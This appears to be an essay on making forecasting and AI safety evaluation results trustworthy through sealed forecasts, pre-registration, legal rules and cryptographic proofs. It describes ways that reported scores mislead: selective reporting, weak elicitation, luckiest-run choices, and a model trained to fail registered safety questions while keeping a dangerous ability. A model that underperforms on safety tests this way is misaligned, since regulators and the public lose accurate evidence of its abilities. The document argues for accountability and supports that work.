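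Metaculus allows only one prize-eligible bot per user and can inspect its code. Its competition rules void all entries from anyone who uses extra accounts to enter more than once. These rules protect the prize money better than the ranking. One developer seems to have entered two of the top five bots, since they were called Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut, though readers can at least see both names.

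### Sealed forecasts and spare accounts

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a system meant to make forecasting records trustworthy without relying on an organizer. Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Every AI agent chooses a probability for each question and posts a salted hash of the whole set on a public blockchain. After the deadline, the agent reveals its probabilities, and a program on the blockchain checks them against the hash. The program calculates the scores once the outcomes are known. Agents can't copy one another because all the forecasts are sealed before any are revealed.

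The main measure is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. If the market gives an event a 60 percent chance, the agent says 80 percent and the event happens, the agent earns

(0.6 − 1)² − (0.8 − 1)² = 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

An agent that copies the market's price at the deadline earns zero, so it gets no credit for information the market already had.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov claim that an agent's record "cannot be falsified or selectively reported". This is mostly true of a single account, because its hashes stay on the blockchain and anyone can count the rounds in which it sealed a forecast and never revealed it. But the paper mentions no penalty for not revealing a forecast and doesn't say how such rounds affect the average. It also doesn't say how long agents have to reveal their forecasts, so it is unclear whether they could wait until they know some of the outcomes.

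If agents could hide their worse rounds, and unrevealed rounds dropped out of the average, their average scores would rise substantially. Suppose an agent is no better than the market but typically differs from it by 15 percentage points on questions with even odds. If it hid the worse half of its rounds, the rest would show an average advantage of about 0.045, more than twice what Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect from a well-calibrated agent.

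The claim fails for a developer with several accounts. Anyone with a blockchain address can take part, and addresses are free. The paper presents Foresight Arena's limit of one forecast per agent per round as protection against duplicate accounts, but the limit applies per address, not per owner. As with the sixteen sealed forecasts, a developer with 128 addresses could submit every possible set of answers to seven questions and guarantee one perfect score. By the paper's estimates, the transaction fees would total at most about 50 cents, and the platform pays them.

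A long record makes selective disclosure much harder, but a developer can still run 20 agents and advertise only the best. If none is better than the market, their results are independent, and each has a 5 percent chance of appearing to beat the market by luck, the chance that at least one does so is 64 percent. The same calculation applies to 20 independent outcomes in a drug trial. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest requiring deposits in the future, but a developer who revealed every agent's forecasts would keep the deposits.

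### How many forecasts it takes to show skill

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also calculated how long an honest record has to be. They assumed that agents typically differ from the market by 15 percentage points and that the questions are close to even bets. The agent's advantage on a single question then has a standard deviation of 0.15, so random variation can easily hide an average advantage of 0.02.

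They wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting a real advantage and no more than a 5 percent chance of seeing one that isn't there. To meet both conditions, the average advantage must be about 2.487 times its own standard error, which is 0.15 divided by the square root of the number of forecasts. For an advantage of 0.02, the required number is

(2.487 × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 348.

| True advantage over the market (Brier score) | Forecasts needed | Rounds of seven |
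|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 348 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 199 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 796 |

Halving the advantage quadruples the number of forecasts needed. The table also assumes that the questions are independent, but seven questions about the same election are not. If the agent's results on questions within a round were correlated at 0.2, it would need about 770 forecasts instead of 348.

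Most short records look unconvincing by this calculation. A developer that reports its system beat the market by 0.02 on 64 questions has less than a fifth of the evidence needed. The 57 market questions behind the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench are also few by this standard.

Foresight Arena's paper contains no real results yet. It says in its introduction that all its numbers come from forecasts recorded on the blockchain, but a later section explains that the leaderboard is simulated and that names such as "claude-opus-4-5" are placeholders. A reader who saw only the table could easily conclude that Anthropic's model had beaten the market. Both authors work for Devnull, a Dubai company, and have a platform to promote.

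### A list of twenty topics

Some companies sell forecasts that don't suit yes-or-no questions, such as lists of research topics they expect to grow. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) proposes a way to judge such lists and applies it to a program owned by the French company Loxyn, which sells the program's lists. Gracia discloses a financial interest in the company.

The program looks for topics in PubMed, a database of medical research, using information up to June 30 of a given year. It must choose exactly 20, so it can't keep adding topics until one succeeds. Three years later, a fixed rule decides what became of each:

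- **Champion:** the number of publications per year has at least tripled from the year before the list, and is at least 100.
- **Failure:** the number has fallen by at least 30 percent.
- **No verdict:** anything else.

Gracia also fixes the comparison group in advance. The program first narrows all the topics in the database to a smaller group of candidates and then picks its 20 from those. He compares it with a random choice from the same candidates. The difference matters a great deal, as his backtest on the years 2017 to 2022 shows:

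| Six lists, 120 places in all | Champions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from all topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Random choice from the candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Loxyn's program | 85 | 3 |

The program found 47 times as many champions as a random choice from all topics would, but only 3.2 times as many as a random choice from its own candidates. The smaller figure measures how well the program chooses among its candidates, while the larger one also reflects how it picks them. The six lists could contain at most 114 champions, because at least one year had fewer than 20. The 85 places cover only 63 distinct topic names, because a topic could appear in more than one year.

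### Shuffling the answers

Gracia tried 262 statistics and 1,320 pairs of them before building the program, so he might have simply kept whatever happened to fit. To measure how well such a search could do by luck, he kept every method's ranking of topics but shuffled the verdicts at random, which removed any real connection between the two. He did this 20,000 times, each time counting the champions that the best method appeared to find. The count never exceeded 47 of 120, while the program found 85.

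This is a good check, and any developer with a backtest could copy it. Unlike a comparison with one random list, it accounts for the number of methods tried. But it covers only the methods in the catalogue. Gracia developed the program over months while he knew the verdicts, and the check can't measure how much he adapted the program to them. On an earlier version of the backtest, the combination he chose after seeing the scores found 88 champions. When he repeated the procedure without looking at the scores, it found 82.

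The shuffling can't detect leaks of later data either. Gracia found that he had approved one revision of the program with a test that used data up to 2025 to judge topics from 2021. That data included the later decline in COVID-19 research. Without the later data, the revision did far worse than the version it was meant to improve.

### Verdicts in 2029 and 2030

Gracia calls the backtest retrospective evidence and says that any claim about future performance depends on six sealed lists, whose hashes he timestamped in September and October 2026. The first five use information up to June 2025, and he will judge them in early 2029. The sixth uses information up to June 2026, and he will judge it in early 2030. The first five come from different versions of the program, so Loxyn could have advertised whichever did best. Gracia prevents this by stating in advance that only the fifth and sixth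 lists test the exact program from the backtest.

He also wrote down what each result would mean. If the new lists match the backtest's rate of about 14 champions in 20, the backtest wasn't too optimistic. If they beat chance but fall short of that rate, the backtest was too optimistic. If they don't beat chance, he promises to publish that the earlier success was an artifact of looking backward.

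These categories need sharper limits. A random list would get about 4.5 champions in 20 on average, and five or more nearly half the time, but Gracia doesn't say how far above chance a list must score. Requiring at least nine would reduce the chance of a lucky pass to about 2 percent.

The record of withdrawn lists is also hard for outsiders to check. Early versions of the first four lists repeated some topics, so Gracia replaced them before showing them to anyone. He left the old timestamps in place and declared the withdrawals. But each timestamp covers a manifest, a file that lists many hashes, and Loxyn shows the manifests only to people who sign an agreement. The public can confirm that the latest manifest, number 54, existed on October 7, 2026, but can't count the other lists Loxyn has sealed.

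Loxyn also keeps the program's design secret, including how it counts publications on a topic. Outsiders can apply the public rule to their own counts in 2029, but they may get different verdicts for topics with several names. For future lists, Gracia plans to have an outside party run the program or hold the sealed files.

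## Registering AI evaluations in advance

Gracia wrote down what each possible result of his sealed lists would mean. AI developers seldom do this for safety tests, even though the results can determine whether a model goes on sale and with what safeguards. The developer usually designs the test, runs it, decides what the score means and publishes a model report (also called a system card) when it releases the model.

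### What developers report now

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, a developer should report the number of questions, an example question and a comparison such as human experts' scores. It should also state what results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit on that point, it must say whether it registered these criteria beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

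*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed of their time. At least one report gave some or all of the required information for 16 of the 23 criteria, but that count combines the best of all three reports. OpenAI met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. Google met no more than 5 of 19 for any test.

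All three reports fell short on the other seven criteria. No developer gave an example question, fully described how it had got the model to perform, or stated concretely what would have proved its conclusion wrong. The standard came out after the reports, so the developers were not breaking a commitment to follow it, and newer reports may be better.

Missing comparisons can make a result look harmless. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (The experts had taken a harder version of one test.)

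The blogger Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, criticized reports on the same generation of models, including OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI had concluded that o3 was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats but could not yet do so. Yet o3 did well on all four biology tests in the report, and matched or beat human experts on three. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its conclusion, but it didn't explain them or say what score would have changed it.

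### When a low score is the flattering one

A company that sells a coding model wants a high score on coding tests, but a low score is usually more convenient on tests of dangerous abilities, because a high one may oblige the company to add safeguards or delay the release.

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do by giving it suitable tools, clear instructions, enough time and several attempts. A developer that does this well for its advertised benchmarks and poorly for its safety tests is selecting its results, even if it publishes every score.

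Stein-Perlman collected several examples of how much elicitation matters:

- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests hadn't shown that.
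- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on part of a research benchmark when Anthropic tested it, and 0.51 when the testing organization METR did. Anthropic had warned that the two scores weren't directly comparable.

He admitted that he had cherry-picked these cases because the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that weak elicitation can hide a great deal, but not how often it does.

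Best-of-N reporting is misleading in an advertisement but often the right choice in a safety test. A criminal trying to break into a bank's computers can try ten times and needs to succeed only once. The same reasoning can apply to other abilities. Anthropic once planned to give its models ten attempts at each task in its tests of AI research skills, because a model that succeeds one time in ten could probably be improved easily.

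The format of a test can also hide an ability. OpenAI tested o3 on troubleshooting virology experiments, using questions with one correct choice, and o3 scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran a harder version in which models had to find every correct choice. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44 percent on this version and o1 scored 35 percent. Readers of OpenAI's report would have missed this improvement. OpenAI hadn't ignored SecureBio's recommendation to use the harder version, because SecureBio published it only after OpenAI's report.

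A developer can also pass an evaluation by reporting only its luckiest run. Suppose it tries ten equally good set-ups, and the scores average 24 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest score will typically be about 19 percent (24 − 1.54 × 3). If the developer's limit for releasing a model without extra safeguards is 20 percent, it can pass by reporting only that run.

Readers can't correct for selective reporting by always adding a few points to a safety score. Companies sometimes want to show that a model is powerful, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview's hacking skills, and may then report the highest score instead of the lowest.

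### PREP-Eval, step by step

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose that anyone who tests an AI system should register the plan first. Two of the ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity. Their protocol has six phases:

1. The team writes down why it is running the test, which system it will test, and what would count as a successful evaluation, including how much uncertainty it will accept.
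2. It chooses its tests, justifies the choice, and specifies how it will analyze the results.
3. It draws up a project plan and asks colleagues to review it. It then submits everything so far to a repository that records the date. This is step 3.2, the pre-registration.
4. It tries out the test on a small scale, fixes any problems, documents the changes and collects the full data.
5. It carries out the planned analysis, and can add others if something unexpected turns up.
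6. It draws conclusions and reviews what went wrong. At step 6.4 it files a final report that explains every departure from the registered plan.

The team can change the plan at any point, as long as it explains the change. It can also leave staff names, exact timelines and sensitive details out of the registered version.

Anyone can use the protocol, but Carro and colleagues designed it mainly for small and medium-sized teams that lack established procedures. They doubt that it covers everything a large developer does with its newest models. They also advise against using it for purely exploratory work, tests with very short deadlines, and routine tests with settled methods. Studies of how much an AI system helps people do something, such as plan a laboratory experiment, may need a different protocol. This is a significant gap because such studies are important evidence about biological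 risks.

The protocol also leaves some opportunities to cheat. A team could run the test first and register the plan afterward. To prevent this, Carro and colleagues propose having outsiders comment on the plan and perhaps require small changes, which a team that has already finished the test can't make. But the protocol lets teams register privately, so the public may never learn that a test existed. It also lets them register through a version control system such as GitHub, where users can set the dates on their own changes, so an outside timestamp would be safer.

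### A test of breaking into networks

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into a company's computers without human help. Before the test, it registers the following plan:

| Item | Registered plan |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether the model needs extra safeguards before release |
| System | The final version of the model, with its usual refusals switched off |
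| Test | 50 simulated company networks |
| Elicitation | Standard hacking tools, ten attempts per network, eight hours per attempt |
| Measure | Number of networks that the model breaches at least once |
| Limit | Ten breached networks (20 percent) or more means extra safeguards |
| Results due | Within 60 days, whatever they are |

PREP-Eval doesn't set a deadline for results, but without one readers couldn't tell a late result from a hidden one.

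Suppose the model can't breach 36 of the 50 networks, and has a 30 percent chance per attempt on each of the other 14. With one attempt per network, it will breach about four (14 × 0.3), or 8 percent. With ten attempts per network, it will breach nearly 14 (14 × (1 − 0.7^10) ≈ 13.6), or 27 percent. Both figures are true, so without a registered plan the developer could look at both, report only the 8 percent and release the model without extra safeguards. If the developer had registered a plan to make ten attempts per network, anyone who compared it with the report would see that nine of the ten were missing.

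Now suppose that during the pilot, an old setting makes the software stop each attempt after one hour. The staff correct the setting and record the change. During the main test, four of the 50 networks crash. The model breaches 13 of the remaining 46, and the final report explains why four are missing.

Readers can then check whether the missing networks matter. The total would be 13 of 50 if the model breached none of the four and 17 if it breached all of them, so it would exceed the limit of ten either way. If the model had breached only eight of the other 46, the total could have been anything from eight to twelve, and the developer would have to repair the four networks before it could claim a pass.

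### Who registers tests today

No AI company appears to have publicly adopted the PREP-Eval protocol. Carro and colleagues tried it on six examples, but five were already published studies and the sixth was invented, so the examples don't test whether the protocol prevents selective reporting.

Pre-registering AI evaluations is more widely supported than practiced. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, has said that it pre-registers evaluations. They also say that RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) recommends pre-registration as a gold standard. Neither example provides a public list that would show which planned tests have no results.

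*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a database of about 102,000 published AI test results on 635 benchmarks. The database's field for a link to a registered plan was empty for all 635. Some plans may exist that nobody had linked to the database, but public registration is evidently very rare.

The database also had scores from only one party for 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark, so a developer's figure could rarely be checked against another. Where several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold in 94 of 181 cases, though different settings or chance could explain many of those differences. Safety benchmarks were better in one respect, since less than 1 percent had scores only from the developer.

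Even organizations that agree to publish their standards may not do so. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a program for testing AI products, asks participants to publish the score that counts as a pass. The developer of PRML, a tool for registering passing scores, read all 29 published case studies and could work out the rule for passing in only three. He reports this count in a funding appeal on Manifund, so he has an interest in finding a problem, but he also published his verdict on each case study.

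Some AI researchers register their plans. *ContextEcho* (2026), which tests whether a model's personality drifts during long programming sessions, released 15 planning documents with a hash for each. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that journals and conferences encourage or require registration, and that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried.

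Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes a public list of AI tests that anyone can use. The list includes the code for the tests but doesn't record who has run them or plans to, so the name "register" could give the wrong impression.

### Why silence isn't enough

A voluntary system might seem enough if readers treated silence as bad news. The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the database, tells its users that "silence about a safety benchmark is itself information." The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out the theory behind this argument in 1981, and Jin and colleagues later tested it with their number-guessing game.

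Suppose 100 developers have each run the same safety test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. Each developer can publish its score or withhold it, but can't lie about it. If readers assume that a silent developer scored 50, the average, every developer above 50 will publish. Those still silent then average 25, so every developer above 25 publishes too, and so on down to the lowest scores.

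The argument depends on readers knowing that every developer has a result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when they don't. Suppose that only 75 of the 100 developers have run the test, and that the other 25 have no way to prove that they haven't. Developers with scores below about 33 will now keep quiet:

- The 25 untested developers would have averaged 50.
- Another 25 have scores below 33, which average about 17.
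- Readers can't tell the two groups apart, so their best guess for any silent developer is the average of all 50, which is 33.

Readers' most accurate guess for a developer that reports nothing is 33, so a developer with a score of 20 looks 13 points safer by saying nothing. In general, if a share *p* of developers has a result, those who score below 100 × √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)) will hide their results.

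| Developers that have run the test | Scores they hide |
|---|---|
| 50% | Below 41 |
| 75% | Below 33 |
| 90% | Below 24 |
| 99% | Below 9 |
| 100% | None |

Even when 99 percent of developers have a result, about one result in eleven stays hidden. AI safety tests are probably much further from full disclosure, because outsiders often don't know which tests a company has run, let alone how many times.

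A registry would fix this by showing which developers have run the test. The 25 with hidden scores would each have an entry without a result, so readers could tell them apart from developers that hadn't tested. Readers would then hold the missing results fully against them, and those with better scores would start to publish. The untested developers would also benefit, because readers would stop assuming that half of them were hiding a score.

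Advance registration works only if developers can't avoid it when they expect a bad result. Either the law must require them to register, or customers and regulators must refuse to accept unregistered results, as medical journals do with unregistered trials. Someone should also publish a list of overdue results, because people tend to be too trusting when information is withheld, as the number-guessing experiment found.

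A duty to publish every result could also lead developers to run fewer tests, since they can't be blamed for results they don't have. Developers therefore need to be required to test for the most serious dangers as well as report what they find.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the first American state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The strictest duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. The law requires these companies to publish a safety framework that describes how they test for dangerous abilities and set limits for them (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments under the framework, and the results.

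The framework is a weak form of registration. A company that promises a particular test in its framework and doesn't run it breaks the law. But the company writes the framework and can keep it general. It can also change its limits after seeing a result, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. This is outcome switching that the company must disclose, but it may do so after the model is already on sale.

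The summary doesn't have to include tests outside the framework. The law does ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that published nine reassuring test results and hid an alarming tenth might violate it. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the state's attorney general would first have to find out about the tenth result.

New York's RAISE Act is very similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, under the bill's text (New York State Senate, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, leaving $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

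The New York law could lead to a registry without further legislation. It creates an office that can consider additional reporting rules to promote safety and transparency, and the office could try to use that power to make companies file their test plans in advance. The office will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, but the list won't include their tests.

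Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Carro and colleagues note that signatories must run state-of-the-art evaluations of the relevant risks. Signatories send a detailed report on each covered model to the Commission's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary. Under the Act, the Commission can also request further documents and evaluate a model itself, so it could discover an unreported test if it knew what to ask for. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine these companies.

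| Rules | Do they reach unreported tests? | Who sees the results? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if the framework promised the test, or if leaving it out makes a statement misleading | The public gets summaries. A state emergency office gets confidential summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models. | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, unless the new office adds rules | As in California, but the confidential summaries go to the new office | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
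| EU code and AI Act | Not automatically, but the Commission can ask for documents | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |

None of these rules requires a developer to announce each test before running it or to publish the number of attempts. The state penalties are also small. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.01 percent of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be about $300 million.

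### What a proof of a score can show

Cryptography can make a score much harder to fake. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It then runs the model on a fixed set of questions and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gave those answers and earned that score. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

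Such proofs take far more computing than the test, which makes them impractical for the largest models. A method that needs less computing is to run the test on a secure chip that signs a record of what it did, but readers must then trust the chip's maker. Either method could also show whether customers are using the model that was tested, which would have exposed the difference between Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick.

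But a proof covers only the run it describes. In the network example, the developer could prove that its model breached four of 50 networks in one attempt each, without mentioning the other nine attempts. It could also repeat a test until the model did badly by chance, and prove that result. The proof also would not show that the developer had trained the model to fail those particular questions.

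A PRML user writes the test's main details, including the passing score, in a small file before the run and publishes the file's hash with a timestamp from an independent authority. PRML's developer acknowledges that this proves only that the user set the passing score before the run. PRML doesn't yet have a standard way to link the file to evidence from the run itself. A dishonest user could also publish hashes of several files with different passing scores and reveal only the convenient file, as a forecaster can with sealed predictions.

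A compulsory registry would make the two tools more useful. The registered plan would fix the model, the questions, the number of attempts and the passing score, and the proof would show that the published result came from that plan. To rule out secret extra attempts, an outsider would still have to run the test, as First Proof does, or inspect the developer's computer logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits with this kind of deep access to non-public information.

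PRML's developer also corrected his own plan in public. His funding appeal originally set a deadline of December 1, 2026 for showing that somebody wanted the tool. In his private records, he later moved the deadline to February 1, 2027 and broadened the definition of success. When he noticed that the public page was out of date, he updated it and added a correction explaining both changes. Readers can therefore judge whether the new test is easier, which they couldn't have done if he had changed the page without saying so.

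### Changing tests and secret plans

An AI developer whose tests change every week could register its standard set of tests once and file a short amendment when something changes. Between amendments, it could explore freely, as long as it labeled those results as exploratory and reported how many set-ups it had tried. The ContextEcho team used a similar approach, fixing its main plan before collecting any data and adding a separate amendment before each extension. Thirteen of its 15 documents carry a lock date in late April 2026, though two amendments were still unsigned drafts.

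Another objection is that a plan can reveal trade secrets or help people misuse a model. Researchers can already keep a registered plan private for a while. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), a study of AI models that predict the effects of actions, registered one of its plans with the Open Science Framework on October 8, 2026. The plan was due to stay private until the end of January, but the researchers made it public on October 28. They couldn't backdate the plan because there was an outside record of the date.

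Some plans, such as those for biological weapons tests, should stay secret much longer. The developer could file the full plan confidentially with a government office, while the public registry showed only the company, the model, the general subject, the date, the hash and the deadline for results. California and New York already require offices to accept confidential risk summaries, and those offices could accept these plans too. Confidential filing is safer than publishing a hash alone, because the office can read the plan even if the developer loses the file, and can notice if the developer files contradictory plans.

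If a developer removes secrets from a plan before publishing it, the plan will no longer match the hash of the original, because any change to a file changes its hash. When the ContextEcho team hid the authors' names for anonymous review, six of the 15 documents no longer matched their published hashes, although the originals did. A developer can avoid this by hashing each section of its plan separately. It can then publish the sections that give the passing score and the number of attempts, which readers could check against their hashes, and keep the dangerous questions secret.

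The last objection is that a developer could train its model on registered questions. In a safety test, the developer might teach the model to fail or refuse those questions while leaving the dangerous ability intact. The public entry therefore shouldn't contain the questions. An outside body could keep a pool of 500 and choose 50 at random after the developer had committed to the final version of the model. If 50 of the 500 had leaked, about five of them would appear in the test on average.

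None of this would catch a developer that ran a test and never registered it. Auditors might find the test in the company's logs, or employees might report it. SB 53 already protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they tell the authorities that the company has broken the law. If the law required companies to register their tests, that protection would also cover reports of unregistered tests.
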